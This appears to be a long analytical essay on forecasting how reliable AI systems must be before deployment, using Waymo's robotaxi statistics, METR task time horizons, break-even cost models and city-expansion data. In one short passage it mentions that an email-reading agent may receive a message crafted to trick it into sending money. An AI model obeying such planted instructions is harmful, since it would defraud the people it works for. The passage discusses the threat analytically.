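In 2013, people died on American roads at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars have a lower death rate, the formula requires about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. A single death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles. Estimating the cars' death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same hundred cars. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe in this sense by test-driving them before release.

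*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) cites similar totals, including 5 billion miles from a Volvo model and 30 billion from one by the driving-technology company Mobileye. It objects that such models use the bell curve, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The objection does not affect the 275 million figure, because Kalra and Paddock derived it directly from the chance of no failures.

More frequent failures take far fewer miles to rule out. There were 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles in 2013, so the formula gives about 4 million miles. This is why Waymo can make a strong statistical case on injury crashes but a weaker one on deaths alone.

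By June 2026 Waymo had driven almost 275 million miles without a human driver. Google had 55 test cars when Kalra and Paddock wrote, too few to reach that total. Waymo accumulated its miles by carrying passengers, so the narrow deployment produced much of the evidence for widening it.

That evidence transfers only in part. Kalra and Paddock calculated their figures for cars that drive everywhere, and they noted that more limited systems would need a different human benchmark. A safer domain makes a low death rate harder to prove. If people die half as often per mile in a taxi's domain, the taxis need 550 million miles to show that they match human drivers there. And if the cars later move to freeways, their city miles will provide little evidence of how safe they are there.

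### Long tasks for AI agents

For AI agents, task length plays a role similar to distance driven. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives each agent a 50% time horizon, the length of software task it has an even chance of completing. Task length is measured by how long a human expert takes.

A company that wants to leave an agent unsupervised needs to know how long a task can be if the agent is to succeed 99% of the time. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple way to work this out. The agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human work, much as a radioactive atom has the same chance of decaying in each minute. This is what would happen if a task were a chain of steps, any of which could end the attempt. If h is the 50% length, the chance of success on a task of length t is

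2^(−t/h),

and the length at which success reaches 99% is

h × log₂(1 / 0.99) ≈ 0.0145 × h.

METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with that set of tasks. An agent at that limit completes half of the jobs that take a person two working days. On this model, its 99% length is 0.0145 × 960 minutes ≈ 14 minutes, so it could be left alone only with jobs that take a person about that long.

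METR's estimates of 80% lengths provide a check on the constant-hazard model, which predicts 0.32 × h. *tdko's Shortform* (2025) reported the GPT-5 figures, and the Claude Opus 4.6 figures are METR's first estimates, from February 2026.

| Model | 50% length | 80% length, constant hazard | 80% length, METR |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 44 min | 25 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 h 30 min | 4 h 40 min | 1 h 3 min |

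Both agents were less reliable on shorter tasks than the model predicts. The second comparison is very uncertain. Soon afterwards, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave Opus 4.6's 50% length as about 12 hours, with a range from 5.3 to 66 hours.

Ord has since changed his mind. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who found that the chance of failure per minute falls as a task goes on. Hamilton's curve, written in terms of the 50% length, is

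2^(−(t/h)^k).

With k = 1 this is the constant-hazard model, but Hamilton's estimates of k for AI agents cluster around 0.6. For an agent with a 50% length of 16 hours, using k = 0.6 instead of 1 reduces the 99% length from 14 minutes to about 50 seconds.

Hamilton's curve cannot be right at very high success rates. Hamilton estimates k at about 0.37 for people doing the same tasks, which would give a person with a 50% length of 16 hours a 99% length of less than a second. METR's curve fits the data slightly better and, by Ord's account, puts the 99% length about 20 times higher. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* describes another model that fits about as well, in which a task's length works like a chess opponent's rating. We can't tell from the available data which model is right at 99%.

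Smooth extrapolation from hours to minutes may also be unreliable. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with task length. Difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks that take humans about 2 minutes and tasks that take them about 30. Giving an agent two-minute jobs instead of half-hour jobs may therefore make it little more reliable.

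METR (2026) estimated that measuring the 99% length directly would take about 300 highly diverse tasks at each length. Kalra and Paddock's formula gives nearly the same number, since ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) ≈ 298. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no agent could score above 98%, so every agent's 99% length would come out as zero.

Success depends heavily on the kind of task, even among tasks of the same length. METR found that on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A constant chance of failure per minute would have produced mixed results on most of them. So a company might get far more than 14 minutes of reliable work from a 16-hour agent by giving it only the kinds of task it always completes. But the company would have to test the agent thoroughly on those kinds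 of task. METR normally runs each task six times, and six successes in a row are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate as high as 39%.

The rate of improvement can be estimated more reliably than the current level. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that the task lengths could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but that their doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation of the analysis. We can use the doubling time to adapt Karpathy's formula to agents. On the constant-hazard model, adding a nine of reliability at a given task length requires the 50% length to grow tenfold, or 3.3 doublings. With k = 0.6, it must grow 46-fold, or 5.5 doublings. At the recent pace of one doubling every four months, a nine takes about 13 months on the first model and 22 on the second.

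These calculations cover tasks that a computer can check. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of November 20, added tasks that need more judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But the newest designs were close to acceptable, while those from a year earlier clearly fell short.

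### Systems that cope with the unfamiliar

The frequency model counts every new kind of case as a surprise, but a surprise isn't always a failure. A driver who has never seen a horse on the road will still slow down for one. A better estimate of failures from unfamiliar cases is

missing mass × chance of mishandling a new kind.

Suppose the missing mass is 0.2%. A car that mishandles half of the new kinds of case fails once in 1,000 cases, and one that mishandles one in 20 fails once in 10,000. The second car has one more nine of reliability with no more experience of rare cases.

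Patel put this objection to Karpathy. Much of the decade spent on self-driving went into giving cars basic perception and some common sense, which developers now get from general models. Without special training, these models can make sense of someone waving traffic down a road. Deploying AI in a new field might then be like taking a current driverless car to a new city, which is hard but does not take ten years. Karpathy partly agreed but doubted that the models generalize so well out of the box. He also thought general software engineering might be the harder problem, because it covers much more than driving.

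The evidence since then favors Patel on how quickly systems become useful in new kinds of work. The best score on the Remote Labor Index's varied projects rose more than sixteenfold in about a year, which is hard to explain if models had to see each kind of project first. But that score, 41.3%, is still below one nine (90%). Waymo's freeway incidents suggest that the last nines depend on particular cases, since its cars repeated the mistake after a fix aimed at it. A forecaster might reasonably expect generalization to speed up early gains in reliability far more than the last nines.

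### Practice in simulation

Simulation lets a company practice rare cases without waiting for them to happen. In addition to driving on roads, Waymo has reconstructed fatal crashes and tested how its system avoids collisions. Once a car has encountered a mattress in the lane, engineers can simulate thousands of mattresses at different speeds and in different light.

Simulation reduces failures on cases the system has seen only once or twice, and simulating variations on a recorded case may also cover some neighboring kinds. It does much less for the missing mass, because engineers cannot simulate a situation that no one has met or imagined. A simulator also cannot replace the 275 million miles of driving unless someone first shows that simulated crashes match real ones, which requires data from real crashes.

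### Kinds that change

Both the power law and the closed list assume that the kinds stay the same. Streets acquire electric scooters, and websites change their layouts. If new kinds keep appearing, the missing mass stops falling at a floor of roughly

share of cases that becomes new each year × years needed to meet and fix a new kind.

Suppose that each year 1% of cases are of kinds that did not exist the year before, and that a company takes three months to encounter a new kind, fix the software and release the update. The floor on the share of cases the software can't yet handle is then 1% × 0.25 = 0.25%, however many miles the cars have driven. A bigger fleet encounters new kinds sooner but doesn't shorten the time needed to fix the software.

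People also create new kinds of cases on purpose. Karpathy's example was putting a traffic cone on a Waymo, and he expected knowledge work to produce its own equivalents. An agent that reads email may receive a message written to trick it into sending money. A trick that works will spread, so a kind of case absent from last month's log can be common this month. Good–Turing estimates assume that cases come from a stable source, which isn't true when attackers study the system and adapt.

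## Working out which failures a deployment can afford

A company can put a driverless car on the road that still can't handle some rare, strange cases, if a person can deal with those cases quickly and cheaply. The deployment pays as long as the help and the remaining accidents cost less than the labor the car saves.

### The break-even rule

For each ride, letter or other unit of work, a deployment breaks even when

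labor saved = running cost + (share of cases passed to people × cost of each) + (rate of uncaught failures × harm of each).

An uncaught failure is an error that does harm before any person or check stops it. Rearranging the rule gives the highest rate of such failures that the deployment can afford:

(labor saved − running cost − cost of help) / harm of each.

Suppose a driverless taxi saves $15 of a driver's time per ride, costs $9 to run, and needs $5 of human help once in 20 rides. Each uncaught failure does $50,000 of harm. (All the inputs here are invented.) The taxi can afford a rate of

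(15 − 9 − 5/20) / 50,000 = 0.000115, or about one in 8,700 rides.

Now suppose that an AI system drafts business letters. Each draft saves $8 of a clerk's time, costs $0.50 to produce and takes $2 of someone's time to check. An error that the checker misses does $20 of harm. The letter system can afford a rate of

(8 − 0.50 − 2) / 20 = 0.275, or about one in four letters.

The taxi has to be about 2,400 times as reliable as the letter system, a difference of 3.4 nines. At the pace Karpathy described for Tesla, adding those nines would take roughly six to eight more years.

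The running cost matters too. If the taxi cost $14 to run instead of $9, it could afford only one uncaught failure in about 67,000 rides.

By the same figures, a car should make a $5 request for help if the chance of a $50,000 harm without it is above one in 10,000. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) treats a similar choice for office work. An organization sets the score an AI answer needs to pass an automatic check, and the number of attempts the AI gets before the task goes to an expert. It tries to automate as many tasks as possible while keeping errors among the released answers below a chosen limit. A high automation rate is not evidence that a system meets that limit.

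The letter example leaves out the cost of rewriting bad drafts, which *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) includes in its model. Suppose the checker catches nine bad drafts in ten and rewrites each for $8. A bad draft then costs 0.9 × $8 + 0.1 × $20 = $9.20 on average, and the system breaks even with 5.50 / 9.20 ≈ 60% of its drafts wrong. Each bad draft would cost $20 unchecked, so checking saves $10.80 per bad draft. If fewer than about 18% of drafts are wrong, that saving doesn't cover the $2 per letter spent on checking, and the company would do better to stop.

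### What Waymo's helpers cost

Waymo relies on customer agents, remote advisers and roadside gig workers, according to Brooks. He says the gig workers get about $20 for a small job such as closing a door, and tow-truck operators use the gig workers' app to find stuck cars. One $20 job in every 100 rides would add an average of 20 cents to the cost of a ride.

Outsiders have to estimate the cost of remote advice from staffing. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, found that all seven driverless-vehicle companies it questioned in 2026 refused to disclose how often their remote staff step in. But Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 advisers on duty at any time, for 3,000 cars and more than 400,000 rides a week. That is 70 × 168 = 11,760 adviser hours a week, or about 106 seconds per ride, including time spent waiting for requests. At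 a hypothetical $30 an hour, remote advice would cost 88 cents per ride.

Forty-three cars per adviser is a high ratio. The AV Market Strategist, a newsletter quoted by Human Progress, reports that the Chinese company Pony.ai had reached 20 cars per remote operator by early 2025, and that Chinese regulators long required about one operator for every three cars. Under that rule, Waymo would need 1,000 people on duty. At the same hourly cost, they would add $12.60 to each ride, so the taxi in the example would lose money even if it never crashed.

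In a letter published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, Waymo said that its cars request help less often per mile than they used to and resolve the vast majority of requests before an adviser answers. But a company may never have a good reason to eliminate help altogether. In the taxi example, help costs 25 cents per ride, or $6.5 million a year at half a million rides a week. If the engineering needed to remove the last requests would cost more than that, the company should keep the advisers. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) models this choice for firms in general. Better AI costs more, so the most profitable level of quality can leave people doing part of the work. Driverless taxis could therefore become a large and profitable business without ever running entirely unaided.

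Helpers also make mistakes. Federal crash investigators found that a Waymo car had illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out after a remote adviser gave the car wrong information. Every company had assured the senator's office that its cars would ignore dangerous advice. A forecaster should therefore count helpers' mistakes among the uncaught failures.

### The San Francisco power cut

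On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote adviser to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that the outage caused a "concentrated spike" in requests and a backlog.

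Waymo (2026) gave California's utilities regulator a timeline. The first signals failed around noon, and for several hours the cars had no notable trouble. At about 5 p.m. the requests began to far exceed their usual volume, and cars waited at intersections for answers. Waymo suspended the service at 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, though not all of these were at dark signals. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and workers had to retrieve the other cars. (Some accounts say that more than 1,500 cars stalled, but that figure counts stops.)

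Some of the harm from this failure fell on the city's emergency services. According to the city's transportation authority, SFCTA, stopped Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters at two fires, including the one at the substation. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that an emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline for first responders.

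Fortune (2025) reports that Philip Koopman, an engineer who studies the safety of driverless cars, called the episode an operational management failure rather than a software failure. That seems right for most of the day, since the cars could cross dark signals, most of them did, and those that stopped did so because they were waiting for people.

### When many cars need help at once

Remote help is cheap because cars rarely need it at the same moment. Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2019), in *Beyond Safety Drivers*, found that a shared pool of remote helpers was already much more efficient than a safety driver in every car. Call centers work out how many staff they need with the Erlang C formula, which gives the chance that a caller has to wait:

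P = W / (1 + A + A²/2! + … + A^(N−1)/(N−1)! + W), where W = (A^N / N!) × N / (N − A).

N is the number of staff, and A is the load, meaning the number of staff that the calls would keep busy on average.

Suppose 70 advisers receive 80 requests a minute and spend half a minute on each (the request figures are invented). The load is 40, and only about one request in 87,000 has to wait. If a power cut doubles the requests to 160 a minute, the load rises to 80, which is more than the number of advisers, so the formula no longer applies. The advisers can answer only 140 requests a minute, so the backlog grows by 20 a minute. After an hour, 1,200 cars are waiting and blocking intersections, and a new request takes almost nine minutes to reach an adviser.

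In traffic, the queue for help can also grow because a car waiting in an intersection holds up the cars behind it, which may then ask for help too. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith noticed that some of the stuck robotaxis were blocking others. He pointed out in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that clearing such a jam may require freeing certain cars first, which is difficult if the system handles each car separately.

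More staff would help with a moderate surge, but no company could afford enough for a whole city. Goodall (2024) estimated in *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* that 19,072 remote operators working in shifts could support all driving in the United States if each car needed five minutes of help once in 397 hours of driving. But Boston alone has about 147,000 vehicles on the road at any moment, and if they all stopped at once, they would need nearly eight times that many operators.

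A problem that affects many cars at once needs a single response. After the power cut, Waymo built a way to mark a whole region as blacked out, so that one person's decision replaces many separate requests. It also added an alert for sudden surges in requests about dark signals. Brooks described the confirmation requests as a leftover debugging feature that Waymo seemed likely to remove. Under the break-even rule, removing them makes sense if the car is unlikely enough to cause harm without them, and the 7,000 crossings are some evidence that it is.

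The repair covers only power cuts, though. On July 4, 2026, Waymo cars ran out of charge in San Francisco's holiday traffic and blocked streets (Popa 2026, *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*). In November, Waymo paused its service in the city after several cars got stuck on flooded streets during a storm (Campbell 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*).

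The same cause can also weaken the fallback. On the day of the power cut, Waymo began recalling cars at about 3 p.m. because some of its own facilities had lost electricity. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) recommends that an organization plan for the loss of a check by stating which errors people must still catch, what evidence they will have, and how it will keep enough skilled people until the response takes effect. But the paper's model assumes that errors arrive at the same rate whether or not the check is working. In San Francisco, the power cut both overwhelmed the advisers and caused the extra requests, so a plan based on the usual rate would have provided too few people.

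An office that uses AI agents could have the same problem. If a software update puts the same mistake in every letter on one day, the clerks who normally fix a few drafts an hour will have to rewrite them all. The average rate of requests for help doesn't show this risk, so a forecaster also has to ask what could make every copy need help at once.

### Where checking is cheap

The break-even rule predicts that, contrary to the usual pattern, a system can come into open-ended use early if the person who gets its output can tell with little effort whether it is any good.

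Chatbots are the clearest example. OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public in November 2022 without a list of permitted subjects, although its answers were often wrong. Someone who asks for a politer version of an email reads the result before sending it, so a bad version wastes only a few seconds.

Mathematical proof is an even clearer case, because a computer can do the checking. If an AI writes a proof in a formal language such as Lean, a program verifies every step. Suppose an AI fails in 999 of 1,000 attempts, and each attempt costs $1 including the check. A valid proof then costs about $1,000, and the program rejects all the failures. A taxi that failed that often would be useless. In July 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof was solving problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad this way. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement means what the mathematician intended.

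Reading an answer doesn't always mean checking it. In 2023, a judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited court cases ChatGPT had invented. The cases would have been easy to look up, but the lawyers had not done it properly. Other work is hard to check even for a careful person, as the faked pictures in the Remote Labor Index showed.

Some errors also take years to appear. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) counts this delay as part of the cost of checking, because the person who approved the work is responsible for it until the outcome is known. An investor who follows an AI's advice on a start-up may wait years to find out whether it was sound. Open-ended use of AI for such advice should therefore come much later, even if the advice is cheap to produce.

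### Who pays for the harm

A company that applies the break-even rule will count only the harm it has to pay for. If Waymo doesn't pay for the ambulance delays its cars cause, the rule will lead it to run more cars than it would if it did. Liability law and regulation can make the company pay such costs.

A court or tribunal can impose costs after a failure. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia held Air Canada responsible for its chatbot's wrong advice about a refund and ordered it to pay about 800 Canadian dollars. An airline could absorb many errors of that size. Regulators can also impose costs in advance. KQED reports that, from July 1, 2026, a California law requires driverless-car companies to let first responders reach a human operator within 30 seconds, so each company has to pay for staff who may be idle on most days. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts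 Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) reports that after the power cut, Missy Cummings of George Mason University argued that governments should also regulate remote assistance.

Injury crashes probably don't limit Waymo's deployment on city streets. Its cars have about 0.67 injury crashes per million miles and drive about ten miles per ride, counting empty trips, or about one injury crash per 150,000 rides. With the hypothetical $5.75 left over from each ride, the company could pay about $860,000 per injury crash and still break even.

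A regulator's response can cost a company far more than a claim for damages. The freeway incidents of November 2026 injured nobody, but Waymo lost its freeway service and then recalled its software again. The recall covered closed freeway lanes and intersections where a person directs traffic, according to Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*. The consequences were much worse for Cruise, which was not entirely open about a 2023 incident in which one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had just hit. General Motors suspended Cruise's operations that year and closed the taxi business in December 2024.

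Suppose a failure of that kind costs a company $1 billion. A taxi service that earns $5.75 a ride can afford one such failure in about 174 million rides, or more than six years of business at half a million rides a week. A forecaster who uses only the cost of a typical accident would set the required reliability far too low.

### Breadth or the cost of failure

According to the long-tail argument, breadth delays deployment. The break-even rule suggests that the cost of an uncaught failure might separate early deployments from late ones better than breadth does. The table sorts four systems by both.

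| | Failures cheap or easily caught | Failures costly and hard to catch in time |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow** | AT&T's operator system (1992) | Waymo's taxis on city streets (2020) |
| **Broad** | Chatbots (2022) | A car that drives anywhere (not yet) |

A self-driving car that can go anywhere meets more rare cases, and its failures can do serious harm, so cars don't show which of the two delays general deployment. Chatbots also handle a wide range of situations, but they were deployed early, which suggests that the harm from failures matters more than breadth.

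A deployment can fail the break-even rule even when its failures do little harm. A robot that folds laundry badly does little damage, and its owner can see the result at once, yet home robots that do general chores still depend on people. They fail the rule because they help too little for what they cost to run. Waymo's taxis can kill when they fail, but restricting their domain made failures rare enough for the service to start.

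How serious a failure would be determines how reliable a system must be, and the breadth of its tasks affects how long it takes to become that reliable. For digital work, it is better to start with how serious a failure would be, because general models already handle many kinds of task, and deployments differ mainly in who checks the result and how much harm a missed error does.

The evidence for this is still limited. Companies can copy chatbots and proof-writing systems at almost no cost, and this may explain their early arrival as much as the ease of checking their output does. An agent that pays a company's bills without supervision would be a better test, because it is just as easy to copy but its mistakes are expensive.

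## Estimating how fast a narrow deployment widens

A system that breaks even in one domain may not break even in the next, so a company has to repeat part of the work for every domain it adds. The time between the first narrow deployment and general deployment depends largely on whether each new domain costs less to add than the one before.

To measure how fast a deployment widens, a forecaster can list its domains in the order they opened and record when each one began testing, took its first outside users, and opened to everyone. Spending on each domain would be more informative, but companies rarely publish it.

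Small differences in the trend matter a great deal. Suppose a company serves 15 metropolitan areas and opens ten more a year, as Waymo did in 2026, on a budget that never changes. The United States has about 390 such areas. If the cost of opening the n-th area is proportional to n^(−b), the time needed to reach all of them is

(15 / 10) × ((390 / 15)^(1−b) − 1) / (1 − b) years.

When b is exactly 1, this becomes 1.5 × ln(26).

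| Each time the number of areas doubles, the cost of the next one | b | Years to reach 390 areas |
|---|---|---|
| rises by 20% | −0.26 | 72 |
| stays the same | 0 | 38 |
| falls by 30% | 0.51 | 12 |
| falls by 50% | 1 | 5 |

The cost of opening each new area could rise, because companies start where the weather is good and there are many customers. The budget can also change. Waymo opened two metropolitan areas in 2025 and ten in 2026, which on a fixed budget would mean the cost per area had fallen by 80%. But it also raised $16 billion at the start of 2026, according to Waymo's *Accelerating our global growth* (2026), so it may just have spent more.

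### Waymo's expansion

| When | Metropolitan areas | Cars | Paid rides a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2025 | 4 | – | 250,000 |
| End of 2025 | 5 | 3,067 | 400,000–450,000 |
| April 2026 | 11 | 3,791 | about 500,000 |
| September 1, 2026 | 14 | at least 3,800 | over 500,000 |
| November 2026 | 15 | 4,488 | over 500,000 |

Waymo keeps its fleet size private, so most of the car counts come from safety recalls, such as *Waymo LLC recalls Waymo 5th Generation Ads* (2025). The ride figures and the latest fleet count are in *What will Waymo or Alphabet report as the weekly paid ride figure*, a forecast by FutureSearch, a company that uses AI to make forecasts.

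Counts of Waymo's areas differ between sources. *Welcoming our first riders in Denver, San Diego, and Tampa* (Waymo, 2026) put the total at 14 on September 1, while *4 Million Trips Per Month* (Herger, 2026) gave 13 above a table that lists 14, and added that San José would make 15. Las Vegas opened two weeks later. In November, Potter counted 15 areas, and Aguilar Prieto reported Waymo's own figure of 13, which may exclude cities where riders still needed an invitation.

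Waymo's deployments in new cities are small. Herger's table, from Bloomberg, lists more than 1,200 cars and 330 square miles for San Francisco, and a few dozen cars and 50 square miles for Tampa. The five oldest areas had about four-fifths of the fleet. In October, Waymo added nearly 250 square miles to five existing areas, about as much territory as five new areas the size of Tampa's, but the number of areas stayed the same.

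Rides have grown more slowly than areas. Waymo provided about 67,000 rides a week per area in early February 2026, when it had six. Even if FutureSearch is right that the true weekly total had reached 550,000 to 700,000 by late November, that is at most 47,000 per area. In California, Hubbard's analysis of state data shows that Waymo's cars drove 18% more miles in the third quarter than in the second but gave 3% fewer rides, and that 47.9% of the miles were driven without a passenger. A count of cities is therefore a poor guide to how many people use driverless taxis.

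### From first driverless trips to open service

| City | Driverless, without public riders | First public riders | Open to everyone | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | March 2022 | Late 2022 | June 2024 | 27 months |
| Dallas | About the end of 2025 | February 2026 | August 4, 2026 | About 8 months |
| Houston | About the end of 2025 | February 2026 | August 20, 2026 | About 8 months |
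| San Antonio | About the end of 2025 | February 2026 | October 14, 2026 | About 10 months |
| Nashville | February 2026 | April 2026 | June 25, 2026 | About 5 months |
| San Diego | July 2026 | September 1, 2026 | October 14, 2026 | About 3 months |
| Tampa | July 2026 | September 1, 2026 | October 14, 2026 | About 3 months |

These stages have become much shorter, but they don't include the earlier mapping and driving with a specialist at the wheel. Waymo sent cars to Denver in the fall of 2025 and carried its first public riders there about a year later. It announced its San Diego service in November 2025, ten months before the first riders.

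The table lists only cities where Waymo has finished, so it has the same selection problem as old forecasts. In February 2026 the company expected to start service that year in Washington, Detroit, Las Vegas, San Diego and Denver, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Co-CEO Outlines Path to 1 Million Weekly Trips in 2026* (2026). Washington and Detroit were not among its 15 areas in November. Including their unfinished waits would lengthen the average.

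### How well forecasters called it

On the public forecasting site Good Judgment Open, 24 people forecast how many US metropolitan areas would have paid Waymo rides without backup drivers at the end of 2025 (*In how many US metropolitan areas will Waymo One*, 2025). Waymo served four when the question opened in May. The final crowd forecast put 83% on "6 or 7", which was correct, and 14% on "4 or 5". Its squared error, summed over the five possible answers, was 0.05, compared with 0.8 for a forecast of 20% on each.

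Forecasters had an easier job than the score suggests. By June, traders on Manifold's *How many US metro areas will Waymo serve* already counted six areas, so the correct answer required Waymo to add at most one more that year. The total also depended on counting San José separately from San Francisco, which the Good Judgment organizers confirmed in a November note. If they had combined the two, the answer would have been "4 or 5" and the crowd's score would have been 1.43, far worse than the score for giving every answer equal probability.

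A longer forecast did worse. Good Judgment Open ran the same question for the end of 2027. When forecasting closed on January 1, 2026, the crowd's median was about 15 areas, with a 42% chance of 13 or fewer. Waymo reached 16 by that question's method of counting in September 2026, more than a year before the end of 2027. The forecasters had seen Waymo's plans, since *Delivering more for our riders in a year of incredible growth* (2025) described early work on more than 20 additional cities in 2026. Waymo opened only half that many, but the forecasters had still discounted its plans too heavily.

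Waymo's target for rides, a million a week by the end of 2026, looks further off. FutureSearch's median forecast for the next figure that Waymo or its parent company will report is 650,000, with a 10% chance of more than 880,000. Waymo's city count beat the outsiders' forecast, but its rides will probably fall well short of the company's own target for the same year.

### What carries over to a new city

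Waymo's best evidence that its software works in new places comes from Atlanta. By the end of March 2026, its cars had driven more than 5.4 million miles there, with 86% fewer injury crashes and 94% fewer crashes that set off an airbag than Waymo's benchmark for human drivers in the same area. Both reductions were statistically significant. Waymo also notes that its cars had no serious crashes in Atlanta, where human drivers would have had about 1.2. That is weak evidence, because a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have had none about 30% of the time (e^(−1.2) ≈ 0.30).

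The rate of remote help is a second measure. In California, Waymo's remote staff assisted stopped cars 4.9 times per 1,000 miles in both the second and third quarters of 2026. The rate should have risen if the added miles were on much harder streets, and fallen if the software was improving quickly. Both may have happened and canceled out, but there is no sign yet that the cars need less help per mile as the service grows.

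Faults also carry over from one place to another. California's freeway ban led Waymo to close its routes in other states too. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a filing with the federal road-safety regulator, attributes earlier construction-zone incursions to cars that failed to recognize a construction zone or prioritized avoiding other hazards. Every car runs similar software, so the whole fleet shares any fault Waymo has not found, though Waymo can also fix a fault in every car at once.

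### What slows each new domain

Some delays come from new kinds of cases. In May 2026, Waymo paused service in Atlanta while it worked on detecting flooded roads, and suspended it in Dallas and Houston ahead of severe storms (Tolomia, 2026). Software updates don't always resolve such cases. After Waymo updated its software for stopped school buses, co-CEO Tekedra Mawakana said the update was not a complete fix because each encounter with a bus is different.

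Permits delayed Waymo's launch in San Diego. Waymo filed its request to expand in California on January 28, 2026, and the state's Public Utilities Commission approved it 198 days later, on August 14 (CPUC, 2026). The first public riders in San Diego rode 18 days after that, so the cars were probably ready before the approval. The same approval covered Waymo's new van, the Ojai, which the company could not charge Californians to ride in until then (Ars Technica, *Free Waymo rides in California*, 2026).

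One permit can cover a large territory. The California approval covers 18 counties, including Sacramento, but Waymo still has to build depots and charging stations, according to eWeek's *Waymo Wins Approval for Wider Robotaxi Service Across California*. Waymo had not opened service in Sacramento by November.

Commercial service in London needs three approvals, each from a different body. Waymo planned to start there in September 2026 but had received none of them by late August, according to *Waymo opens driverless rides in Las Vegas* (Popa, 2026). In July, a director at the city's transportation authority said she did not think there was a rush to issue guidelines.

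Local politics can stop a deployment before there is a permit to apply for. New York City has no rules for fully driverless service, so a company cannot speed up approval by improving its cars. Politics is also hard to observe from outside. In July 2023 the California commission postponed for a month its decision on paid driverless rides in San Francisco, although its staff had recommended approval. Taxi drivers were preparing to protest at the time, but 48 Hills' *CPUC delays decision on robotaxis in SF; drivers ask for loan repayment* (2023) found no clear reason for the delay.

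The supply of cars limits the number of rides more than the number of cities. Waymo's fleet grew by 46% between the recalls of late 2025 and November 2026, while the number of metropolitan areas it serves tripled. Waymo can start service in a new city with a few dozen cars, so 1,400 extra cars could have opened more than ten cities. Doubling the number of rides would also have required each car to give more rides. Waymo is adding the Ojai and a Hyundai model to its fleet of aging Jaguars, which should ease this limit.

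Profit has probably not set the pace of expansion so far. eWeek's *Waymo Accelerates* judged Waymo almost certain to be losing money, and investors have been willing to fund service in cities that do not yet cover their costs. Small towns may be different, since a car there would spend more of its day waiting or driving empty, and a depot would not be worth building even for patient investors.

A forecaster should ask which of these limits applies to the next domain, since it may differ from the limit on the last one. Waymo needs only one permit for much of California and has to solve driving in snow only once, but the number of cars it needs grows in proportion to its rides. If permits are the limit, one decision may open many cities at once, so the number of areas served would jump instead of rising smoothly.

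### The case that widening stays gradual

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and the adoption of those products. Adoption is only as fast as organizations change their habits, rules and equipment. When factory owners first bought electric motors, many replaced the steam engine with one large motor and gained little. The large gains came decades later, after owners had rebuilt their factories around small motors at each machine.

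Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that where mistakes are dangerous, developers can't learn everything about failures in a laboratory, so they have to deploy at a small scale, collect evidence and then expand. Waymo's history fits this pattern well. People can also use a product without depending on it. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. Brooks's rule that deployment at scale takes 20 years or more leads to a similarly slow forecast.

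Ege Erdil also expects a late date, with a median of 2040 for full automation, but for a different reason. He sees about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. He has argued that AI research needs computing power and experiments as well as ideas. If so, a company that copies its best researcher a million times will soon have more ideas than it can test.

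### The case that general models change the pace

The counterargument is that old technologies had to enter each domain separately, while a general model learns many domains in the same training run. In the 20-city calculation, the median dates for the first and last cities were 3.3 and 30 years away when the waits were independent. If shared causes accounted for 90% of the variance, the log spread between cities would be 0.6 × √0.1 ≈ 0.19, and the medians would be about 7 and 14 years away. The more the domains depend on shared causes, the less general deployment lags behind narrow deployment. Robot trials in unfamiliar homes and the rapid rise in agents' scores on varied freelance projects suggest that shared causes account for a growing part of the variance.

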